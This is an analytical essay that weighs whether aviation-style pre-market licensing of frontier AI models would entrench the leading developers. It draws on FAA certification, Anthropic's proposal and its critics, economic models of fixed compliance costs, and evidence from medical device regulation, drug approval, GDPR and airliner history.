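# Would aviation-style pre-market licensing entrench the leading AI developers?

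## Aircraft certification and the charge that an AI version would protect the largest developers

Pre-market licensing forbids a company to sell or release a product until a public authority, or a body it has authorised, approves the product. Airliners and medicines are both subject to such a rule. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, should face something similar. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Critics replied that an FAA for AI would protect Anthropic and the few companies of its size from all smaller ones. They can point to the market for large jets, which Boeing and Airbus have had almost to themselves for decades.

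### How an airliner reaches the market

A new American aircraft design needs three approvals before an airline may fly the finished aircraft: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. One section of federal law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, governs all three. Under that section, the head of the FAA "shall issue" a type certificate on finding that the aircraft's design and manufacture are sound, that it performs properly and that it meets the agency's minimum standards. The section does not cap the number of certificates or let the agency reject an applicant because the market already has enough manufacturers. A type certificate does give its holder some control over rivals, since another company needs the holder's permission to build to the same design.

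The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft certification into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the agency on the project and applies. The FAA then fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules the design must meet, and adds special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover. Next, the manufacturer writes certification plans stating which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are good enough. While the manufacturer prepares its factory, the agency audits its quality system. After ground and flight tests and FAA inspections of the prototypes, the agency issues the type certificate. The last phase ends with the production certificate.

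Airliners go through this process under the strictest design rules, those for the "transport" category. The category includes any multi-engine airplane with more than 19 seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds, according to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes*. The manufacturer of such an airplane must also give the FAA a full account of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. A company that knowingly withholds this information risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

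The production certificate concerns the company more than the aircraft. The FAA's *Production Certificates* describes an audit of the applicant's organisation, facilities and quality system. The holder cannot transfer the certificate, and the FAA can suspend or revoke it. Holders need much less paperwork for each new aircraft, because they can obtain airworthiness certificates without further proof that the aircraft matches the design. A manufacturer with only a type certificate may still build aircraft, ordinarily for six months at most, but must present each one for inspection. The FAA warns that its limited resources may delay those inspections. Aviation manufacturers therefore already face longer waits if the FAA has not yet approved their production systems.

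The manufacturer's obligations continue after approval. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* require the certificate holder to report a listed failure, such as an engine failure or a fire caused by a faulty system, within 24 hours of determining that it occurred. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* defines as a legally enforceable rule to correct the condition.

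### Counterparts in AI

The type certificate translates most easily, as approval of a trained model and its safeguards before release. The production certificate fits less well because a model can be copied exactly, without the defects a factory can introduce when it builds another aircraft. An auditor would instead examine how the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and checks each update. An airworthiness certificate would cover a single deployment, such as a model that a hospital has connected to its patient records. Continuing duties would consist of reporting incidents and complying with orders to repair or withdraw a model.

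Those orders work only if the developer still controls the copies. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the parameters, since anyone can then download, run and modify the model on their own machines.

A licence can apply to a developer, a model or a particular use, and the choice affects who bears the burden. Refusing a developer licence shuts a company out altogether. A model licence leaves the company in business but adds expense and delay to each new release. A licence for a particular use falls mainly on the customer, as a driving licence falls on the driver rather than the carmaker. These licences can be combined. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) sketches a scheme in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it.

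Any such scheme must also define which models it covers. The usual test is a compute threshold, a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. A regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model. But training compute is only a proxy for capability, and as training becomes more efficient, models below a fixed threshold can do what once required a model above it. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an early critique, noted that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

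### What Amodei proposed

Amodei would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold in four risk areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Based on the results, the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and include protections against political favouritism.

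The detailed version is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework together with the essay, and no provision in it makes an ordinary release wait for the government's consent. Developers above certain size thresholds (10<sup>25</sup> training FLOP, plus either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending) would test their own models, publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Under the option that Anthropic sets out for blocking or deterring releases, the agency could step in on four grounds:

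- the developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. In one variant, it would have to go to court for any of these remedies.

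If the regulator does nothing, an airliner stays on the ground, but a model can still go on sale under Anthropic's framework. Delay is one of critics' main objections to licensing, and the framework would cause much less of it than a type certificate does. But the essay calls for mandatory testing and a power to block releases in plainer terms than the framework, and Congress could follow the aviation analogy more closely than the framework does. The charge of entrenchment is therefore worth testing against true pre-market licensing as well as Anthropic's own text.

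### The charge

The dispute predates Amodei's essay. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke its licences. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) was written by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which administers more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. His experience there had persuaded him that licences are inherently anti-competitive. In his view, only those chosen for a licence could take part, the lack of competition discouraged innovation, and licensees turned their economic power into political power, which they used to weaken the public obligations attached to their licences.

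That first-hand testimony applies only partly to aircraft-style licensing. Radio frequencies are scarce, and a licence to use one commonly keeps others off it, whereas a type certificate for one airliner does not prevent the next applicant from getting one. The Brookings essay notes that AI algorithms are not scarce as the airwaves are. The political half of the argument does carry over, since a company that has passed through an expensive approval process has reason to defend it.

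*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* took the political argument further, treating the lobbying for licences as itself a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it governs. It argued that licensed companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Even Smith, who thought licensing could work, warned that sprawling and overly complex requirements might entrench a handful of powerful companies.

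In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who served as the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a further exchange in August 2026. The DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences in the United States, and it is known for long waits. Sacks wrote that a DMV for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

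The point about China is separate from the rest, because a licence could slow every American developer equally without entrenching any of them against the others. Competition from China matters to entrenchment only where Chinese models compete for the same customers, as some do. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how Sacks used a strong Chinese release to argue against approval gates.

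Sacks's case also relies heavily on Anthropic's motives, which outsiders cannot determine. But licensing could favour the largest developers even if every company asking for a licence is sincere. Much of the cost of approval is the same for large and small developers, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Waiting for approval does more harm to a start-up with one product and a year's cash than to a company that can keep selling its existing models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out in July 2026 that the established companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a complicated certification process. They also know most about testing frontier models, so regulators will rely on their advice when writing the tests. An open-weight developer may be unable to promise what the licence requires, because it cannot recall or repair copies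 that other people hold.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied in a post on X in August 2026 that fair and objective institutions can decentralise power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He called it a false choice to say that power must either go to a chosen few through regulation or spread widely without it. He said Anthropic had tried "very hard" to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. His examples were California's SB 53, a transparency law that exempts companies below a size threshold, and a testing process that Anthropic had urged the government to adopt, with more rigorous tests for frontier models than for those behind them. He wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

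If such exemptions work as intended, they answer a good part of the charge, because an exempt start-up does not have to pay for approval or wait for it. They help a successful start-up less, since it loses its exemption at about the point where it begins to threaten the leaders. A rule could therefore leave entry easy and still make it hard to catch up with the largest developers. Amodei's account of Anthropic's intentions is also no evidence of what a statute would do after Congress had amended it and an agency had applied it for some years.

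Kahn largely sided with Amodei and offered San Francisco's restaurants as a counterexample. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they comply with food-safety and labour rules that are probably easier for big chains to meet. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about a business in which each new product requires an enormous investment before the first sale. Aircraft are the closer comparison for that kind of business.

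### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment here means a lasting fall in rivals' ability to enter a market, grow or survive, compared with their ability without the rule. A licence that delays every release by two months burdens developers, but it doesn't entrench any of them if challengers then catch up as fast as before.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether licensing entrenches the leading developers. The most direct is entry, meaning how many new companies release a model of the class the rule covers and how long they take to do so. Survival is the share of those entrants that are still building their own models some years later, rather than having closed or sold themselves to a larger rival. Market shares are informative mainly when they change, because a market whose four leaders change order every year is healthier than one whose six leaders always stay in the same order.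 Prices need the most careful interpretation. If the price of a given level of AI capability is already falling quickly, a licence could do harm by slowing the fall, and customers would see only that prices were still going down.

All four need a comparison with how the same market would have developed over the same period without the licence. Suppose that five companies compete at the frontier when a licence takes effect and that three remain five years later. If only three would have remained anyway, the licence did not reduce their number. If all five would have remained, the licence removed two competitors. If training costs would have reduced the number to two, the licence preserved one competitor, perhaps through an exemption that gave a challenger time to grow. Counting companies before and after cannot distinguish these cases, because the number falls from five to three in each.

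This is a practical difficulty because the AI industry may become concentrated whatever governments do. Amodei argued in the August post that the technology tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. He pointed to the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more computing power, which favors whoever can buy the most of it. He did not think open-weight models were enough to solve the problem, since running them also takes chips. The argument is convenient for a company accused of seeking a protected market, but that does not affect the economics behind it.

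Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes Sacks as saying that five major American companies were "vigorously competing on frontier models", though he added that the situation could change. Six months later, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported Amodei's unease at how suddenly power in the industry had concentrated. Congress passed no AI licensing law between the two remarks. If a licence were later introduced and the number of competitors fell from five to three, the drop would therefore be weak evidence that the licence was responsible. Even if the number stayed at five, the licence could still have reduced competition, since there might have been eight companies without it.

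Nobody can observe the market that would have existed without a licence, so researchers approximate it by comparing companies just above and just below a threshold, countries with and without a rule, or one industry before and after a change in the law. Developers would still face other rules without a licence. Sacks himself would rely on product liability, under which injured people can sue the maker, and Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union's strict product liability regime extends to standalone software from 9 December 2026. In the United States, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's review of frontier models before release is voluntary in name only. A statutory licence would entrench the leading developers only to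 the extent that it held rivals back more than these arrangements already do.

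## How the cost of approval changes the number of competing firms

Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon costs about the same whether the model will have ten thousand users or a hundred million, and so does writing the safety documents for the agency. These are fixed costs, meaning they do not grow with sales. A $10 million approval takes 10% of a year's revenue from a developer with $100 million in sales and 0.1% from one with $10 billion. A fee of 1% of revenue would take the same share from both.

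*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a heavier compliance burden can entrench monopolies. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, acknowledges that smaller firms may be unable to afford an expensive approval process. The number of competitors that a given approval cost removes depends on the size of the market and on how much each firm must spend regardless of approval.

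### A worked example

Economists often approach this problem with the Cournot model, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Suppose that

P = a − bQ

where P is the price, Q is the total output of all firms, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is the amount by which the price falls for each extra unit. Every unit costs c to produce. Each firm also pays a fixed cost, F, to be in the market at all.

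If n identical firms compete, each does best by producing (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units, and the price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives a firm's profit before it pays the fixed cost. New firms enter as long as that profit would cover F, so the number settles where

(a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) = F

Suppose (a − c)²/b, which measures the size of the market, is $3.6 billion a year. Five firms then each earn $3.6 billion divided by 36, or $100 million, before fixed costs. If each firm's fixed cost F is $100 million, all five just break even, and a sixth would lose money. If approval adds $44 million a year, F rises to $144 million. Five firms can no longer cover that, so one leaves. The remaining four each earn $3.6 billion divided by 25, or $144 million, and break even.

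| Number of firms | Highest fixed cost each can cover | Price minus unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about $73 million | (a − c)/7 |
| 5 | $100 million | (a − c)/6 |
| 4 | $144 million | (a − c)/5 |
| 3 | $225 million | (a − c)/4 |

When the number of firms falls from five to four, customers pay higher prices because the margin between price and unit cost grows by a fifth, and total output falls by 4%.

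A 44% rise in fixed costs is large, however. Because n + 1 varies with the inverse square root of F, an approval that adds only 5% to fixed costs lowers n + 1 by about 2.4%. The number of firms must be a whole number, so in a single market the increase either has no effect or removes an entire competitor. If each firm's fixed cost was $90 million before the rule, the extra 5% raises it to $94.5 million and all five firms stay. If it was $98 million, it rises to $102.9 million and one firm has to leave. A small approval cost therefore matters most where the weakest firm was already close to failing.

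Spending $50 million a year on approval would add 5% to the research bill of a company at the $1 billion research threshold in Anthropic's framework, but it would double the fixed costs of a start-up that spends $50 million on everything else. On these figures, a licence would do little to reduce the number of companies already at the frontier, and the danger is that it would also apply to much smaller ones.

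Market growth can hide a licence's effect on the number of firms. If the market in the example grew by 44%, it would support five firms again despite the higher fixed cost, but without the licence it would have supported six.

The model assumes that firms are identical and sell identical products, whereas AI developers differ widely in quality and cost. It also treats the fixed cost as given, while a frontier developer chooses how much to spend on training and may spend more because its rivals do. The example shows the direction of the effect and its rough scale, but it is not a forecast of how many AI companies would remain if a licence were required.

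### Waiting for approval

A start-up with $24 million in the bank and expenses of $2 million a month can last a year without revenue. If it waits seven months for permission to sell its first product, it has five left to find customers or raise more money from investors.

In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same month, the government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models for everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Both companies still had earlier models to fall back on, but a developer with only one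 model would have had no product to offer the public.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices before they are sold. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School reported that the first device in a new category spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in review than the devices that followed it. She roughly calculated that a delay of that length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Her data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

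Stern found little connection between a technology's novelty and its approval time, which suggests that reviewers' need to understand new technology explains little of the delay. For example, the FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator in 1983, and from 1998 it put some modified versions into a new product category. The first devices in that category still faced the delay, although the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for years, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Written guidance did speed up approval. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes an earlier draft of the study, says that Stern examined nine kinds of device for which the FDA had specified what an application should contain and how it would judge the results. Later approvals came about 40%, or 6.1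 months, faster.

Small companies were less common among first entrants than among followers. In the earlier draft, the share of firms short of finance was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants. Stern considers this consistent with delay hurting such firms more. But this is a correlation, and small companies may avoid being first for other reasons, such as the expense of clinical trials.

Applied to AI, her main result partly weakens the claim that licensing would entrench the leading developers. Those developers are the most likely to take a new class of model through an untried review, so they would face the longest delays, while their rivals would apply after the regulator had learned what to ask for. A start-up would be at a disadvantage, however, if it had an unusual design that did not fit the existing tests. Published criteria would help in both cases, but the federal government has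 so far declined to publish the framework for frontier models that it reportedly finished in early August 2026, according to the Center for American Progress.

Drug approval has more clearly favoured large companies. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* analysed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. Bigger companies got faster decisions mainly because the FDA knew them from past submissions and because it favoured early entrants to the market for a disease, where patients were pressing for treatments. Familiarity can speed approval without favouritism or regulatory capture. An AI laboratory that has already put several models through government testing would probably have the same advantage over a newcomer.

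Delay also uses up part of a product's useful life. In the European Union, patents on medical devices run from the date of filing, so a longer safety assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of EU device rules, reports a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices, to make up for the lost time, would raise development effort aimed at the EU by an estimated 13.5%. That estimate depends on the model's calibration. An AI model loses its commercial value to the next generation of models, usually long before any patent would expire, so each month of delay uses up a larger share of its useful life.

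### How an incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a dominant firm can profit from a burden that falls on every firm, as approval does. In the model, a fringe of small firms surrounds one large firm. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until the next unit would cost more than it sells for. The large firm serves the remaining demand, which economists call its residual demand. If a rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe produces less at any given price, and the large firm can sell its old output for more. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

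How far the price rises depends on how easily customers and small firms adjust. If the large firm keeps its output constant, the price goes up by the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) divided by

1 + ε/((1 − σ)ε<sub>s</sub>)

where σ is the large firm's market share, ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and ε<sub>s</sub> is the percentage by which the fringe's output grows in response to the same rise. Take a large firm with half the market, with ε equal to 1 and ε<sub>s</sub> equal to 2. The divisor is then 2, so a rule that adds $10 to the fringe's cost per unit raises the price by $5. If the rule costs the large firm $2 per unit, it makes $3 more on each unit than it did before.

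Salop and Scheffman pointed out that this is an easier way to hurt rivals than selling below cost, because the large firm does not have to lose money first or drive its rivals out of business. They listed product standards and other government regulation among the possible methods, and mentioned the Pennington case, which concerned an industry-wide wage contract. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the higher wages in that case hurt the smaller competitors, which relied heavily on labour, more than the dominant firms, which relied on machinery.

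Most of the cost of an AI licence, however, would come from one-off tests, which don't make it more expensive to serve the next customer and so give a small developer no reason to raise prices. This cost can still drive some firms out and deter others from entering. In the earlier example, five firms each earn $100 million and spend $100 million. If one fails for reasons unrelated to regulation, a newcomer could ordinarily take its place and break even. But if a licence has meanwhile added $20 million to every firm's fixed cost, the newcomer would pay $120 million to earn $100 million, so it stays out. The four remaining firms now earn $144 million each and pay $120 million, which leaves each $24 million a year better off, even though the licence costs it the same as it would cost the newcomer.

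The incumbents' gain depends on customers lacking alternatives. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the gain disappears if demand is perfectly elastic, meaning that buyers would leave at the slightest price increase. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model a few weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal and then published the weights, as Fast Company Middle East notes. If an American licensing rule left such models alone, the leading American developers would have little room to raise prices, but they would have much more if the rule shut those models out of the American market.

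Some evidence suggests that large firms have profited from regulation. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated the effect of FDA rules on American drug companies, using productivity trends in the United Kingdom to indicate what would have happened without the rules. The smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost only a little productivity, and weaker competition raised their sales by more than enough to make up for it.

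Of the studies of approved products, this one is the closest match to the charge against Anthropic. Drug makers, like AI developers, spend heavily on research before they know whether they have a product, and the rules studied were true pre-market approval. However, the result depends on the assumption that American companies would otherwise have followed the British trend. Another limitation is that Thomas measured research productivity and sales, and a company can lose much of its productivity without leaving the market.

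### Approval as proof of quality

Approval can also help newcomers. George Akerlof explained the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average value of the cars on sale, and the price falls again.

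Like the owner of a good used car, an unknown AI developer may be unable to show buyers that its product is reliable. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a reliable model and $20,000 for an unreliable one, and thinks an unfamiliar supplier is equally likely to offer either. It will pay up to $60,000. If a reliable model costs $70,000 a year to supply, a newcomer that has one can't sell it without losing money. A certificate the hospital trusted would let the newcomer charge up to $100,000, so it would be worth buying for up to $30,000 a year per customer. A well-known company would gain less from the certificate because the hospital already trusts it.

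In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland studied markets with a lemons problem, where buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. He found that a compulsory minimum standard improves such a market in a number of cases, though it is not generally the ideal remedy, and that an industry allowed to set its own standard is likely to set it too high. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, later showed that some of Leland's results depend on assumptions about suppliers' costs. He agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable and concluded that a lemons problem alone does not justify one.

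Sellers can also prove quality without a ban on unapproved products. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) describes how voluntary certification spreads from the top down. The highest-quality sellers get certified first, which lowers the average quality of the uncertified sellers. The next best then have a reason to get certified, and so on. The blog Healthcare Economist reports that Leland himself thought certification would probably work better than licensing. Voluntary certification lets a newcomer prove its quality, while a company that cannot afford the test can still sell to customers willing to take the risk.

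Medical device regulation offers some evidence that the benefits of testing can justify its cost. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing before devices could be sold. Stricter American testing made entry slower and more expensive, but it appeared to give buyers valuable information. Grennan and Town estimated that American requirements were close to the best level and that Europe would have gained from more testing. Their estimate measures the combined benefit to buyers and sellers, which can rise even if testing leaves fewer sellers in the market.

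How much a certificate helps an AI newcomer depends on what the tests cover. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records mainly wants to know whether the summaries are accurate, and a pass in Amodei's four risk areas would not show this. The certificate would most help a newcomer selling to governments, banks and other customers that make security a condition of purchase.

*Safety vs. Performance* (2024) identifies another force that can help newcomers. It models a market in which companies train AI systems both to perform well and to meet safety objectives, and users choose whichever system performs best. An established company has a reputation to lose, so it is under more pressure to give up some performance for safety. A newcomer under less pressure can therefore compete from a weaker starting position than it could if the pressure were equal. Because this advantage comes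 entirely from the difference in pressure, a licence that held every developer to the same standard would remove it, while one that applied only to the largest developers would strengthen it.

### Devices that moved to lighter review

Because the theories conflict, evidence from cases where approval became cheaper is useful. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied medical devices that the FDA had moved to a less demanding class. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and full approval. Class II devices typically need to be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices require little more than registration of the factory. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

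Rogers examined 12 types of device that went from Class III to Class II and 56 that went from Class II to Class I. He used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each type with the change over the same years in similar types that were not reclassified. As checks, he repeated the comparison with devices for related ailments and with devices that the FDA reclassified only later. The reclassified and comparison devices had followed similar trends in the decade before reclassification, which makes it more likely that the differences afterwards came from the lighter rules.

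After a move from Class III to Class II, the number of companies submitting their first ever device rose by 600%. The base was small, at 0.1 new companies a year for each type of device, so the increase was from one new company a decade to roughly seven. Established companies also moved into the reclassified products. Matthew Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft, put the increase at 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5, with only about 30% of it from new entrants.

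Firms with little experience of the agency nonetheless had the largest proportional gains. Rogers ranked companies by their total past approval delay and found that submissions from the least experienced quarter rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Patenting rose most among the companies with the fewest assets. Many newcomers also lasted. Rogers looked up 20 new makers of spinal implants that had applied after a 2008 reclassification. One was a subsidiary of another company, and other companies acquired only two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

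Competition increased after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but this did not measurably lower the price of the procedures that used them. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, new-firm entry, measured by patents, rose by 72%, and procedure prices fell by 32%. The estimated price drop was closer to 13% when Rogers used human coders instead of a language model to match devices to procedures.

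The safety results also differ between the two moves. Serious incidents did not change consistently when devices went from Class III to Class II, though Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. When devices went from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing they had complied with FDA rules, and they lost that defence when the rules no longer applied. Large companies with assets to lose improved safety the most. A later deregulation, in 2015, did not change makers' exposure to lawsuits and produced no such improvement.

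For AI, this is good evidence that heavy approval costs keep out inexperienced companies in particular, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Rogers measured the effect of removing a burden from established products, and some makers already had devices ready that they couldn't sell profitably under the old rules. A new AI licence would add a burden, in a market where the leaders have already built their businesses. The FDA had also chosen these devices because they seemed comparatively safe. Frontier models are far younger than the ages at which Rogers estimates that moving a type of device to a lower class stops making its incidents more severe, which are about 30 years for Class III and about 63 for Class II.

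### When customers choose the safest supplier

A rule can also favour large companies by changing which suppliers their customers choose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It requires compliance rather than a licence. It made websites responsible for the data they shared with outside suppliers of services such as advertising and audience measurement, and many websites responded by using fewer suppliers.

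*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which suppliers' technology more than 27,000 leading websites loaded for a simulated French user during 2018. One week after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep large suppliers, so the concentration of the supplier market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook increased their relative shares. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that it came from the websites' choices rather than their users'. A website may have kept a large supplier because its product was better or because it seemed less likely to break the law.

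By the end of 2018, both figures had returned to their pre-law levels. The exception was advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its earlier level at the end of the year. Most of the effect was therefore too brief to count as entrenchment.

The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they saw others do so without penalty. The use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, which could hide a continuing effect of the law, and the researchers had no clean control group to separate the two. They had data on who supplied whom, but not on prices.

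Banks and hospitals that buy AI could behave as the websites did. If they are liable for harm done by a model they install, they may prefer a supplier with a large legal department and the money to pay compensation. Liability law alone could create that preference, even without licensing. Licensing might even weaken it, because a small developer could show customers the same approval as a large one. The websites, by contrast, had to judge for themselves which suppliers complied.

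## Why so few companies build airliners

Airliners are the critics' standard example of a certified industry with hardly any competition left. In 2025, Airbus delivered 793 commercial aircraft (Airbus, 2026) and Boeing delivered 600 (Boeing, 2026), giving Airbus about 57% of the pair's total. Airbus was still ahead in October 2026, with 74 deliveries (Orient Aviation, *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October*, 2026) to Boeing's 46 (CAPA, *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*, 2026).

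Airbus and Boeing cannot keep up with demand. At the end of 2025 Airbus had 8,754 unfilled orders and Boeing had more than 6,100 (Boeing 2026). At that year's pace, filling them would take Airbus roughly eleven years and Boeing roughly ten. A wait that long would normally attract new manufacturers. Certification may be one reason they stay away, but most of the companies that once competed with Airbus and Boeing left for other reasons.

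### How the other makers left

Around 1960 an airline could order a jet from Boeing, Douglas or Convair in the United States, from de Havilland or Vickers in Britain, or from Sud Aviation in France. Convair, a division of General Dynamics, gave up first. Its 880 and 990 jets reached airlines after the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8. It built only 102 of them, and General Dynamics lost about $425 million. Douglas had plenty of orders but too little cash to build the aircraft, and in 1967 it merged with McDonnell, a maker of military jets.

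Lockheed entered the jet airliner market in the early 1970s with the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body (an airliner with two aisles) that competed with McDonnell Douglas's similar DC-10. When Rolls-Royce, which supplied the L-1011's engines, collapsed in 1971, Congress had to guarantee $250 million of loans to keep Lockheed in business. Benkard (2004) calculated in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* that the L-1011 sold for less than it cost to build during almost all of its 14-year production run. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on those sales, on top of the $2.5 billion it had spent on development. It stopped production in 1984 after building 250 aircraft.

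European governments backed a series of national airliners, most of which sold poorly, before France and West Germany pooled their efforts in Airbus in 1970. The Dutch company Fokker, whose largest jet had about 100 seats, went bankrupt in 1996 after its German parent, Daimler-Benz, stopped funding it. A year later McDonnell Douglas merged into Boeing. The Federal Trade Commission, which reviewed the merger, no longer considered McDonnell Douglas a meaningful competitor in airliners because its planes were selling so badly.

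Bombardier of Canada was the last Western company to challenge the two leaders. In 2008 it launched the CSeries, a jet with 100 to 150 seats. Canadian regulators certified the first version in December 2015, and American and European regulators followed in June 2016. But development went billions of dollars over budget, and the Quebec government had to put in $1 billion. Boeing then complained to the American authorities that Bombardier was selling subsidised aircraft below cost, and in 2017 the Commerce Department proposed duties of almost 300%. That October, Bombardier agreed to give Airbus a majority stake in the programme for no cash. The US International Trade Commission blocked the duties three months later, but the deal went ahead, and Airbus now sells the aircraft as the A220.

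Convair, Lockheed, Fokker, McDonnell Douglas and Bombardier all had certified airliners on sale when they left the market. The immediate causes of their exits were weak sales, high production costs and lack of cash. Certification may also have contributed, because it added to the costs each company had to recover. This list also leaves out any company that ran out of money before its airliner was certified.

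### Development costs

A newcomer first has to pay to develop an aircraft, which has become far more expensive. *Aircraft development costs*, a table adapted from a 2010 book by the geographer John Bowen, puts the development cost of the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, at $4.3 million in 2004 dollars. Developing the DC-6 ten years later cost $144 million. Among jets, the figure rose from $1.3 billion for the Boeing 707 in 1958 to $3.7 billion for the 747 and $7.0 billion for the 777. Airbus spent $14.4 billion on the A380, and Boeing $13.4 billion on the 787.

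The 787 cost about ten times as much to develop as the 707 after adjusting for inflation, though these numbers are rough. According to Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, Boeing expected to spend $5.5 billion over five years on the 787 but took nine years and spent four times as much. The total, about $22 billion, is well above Bowen's figure.

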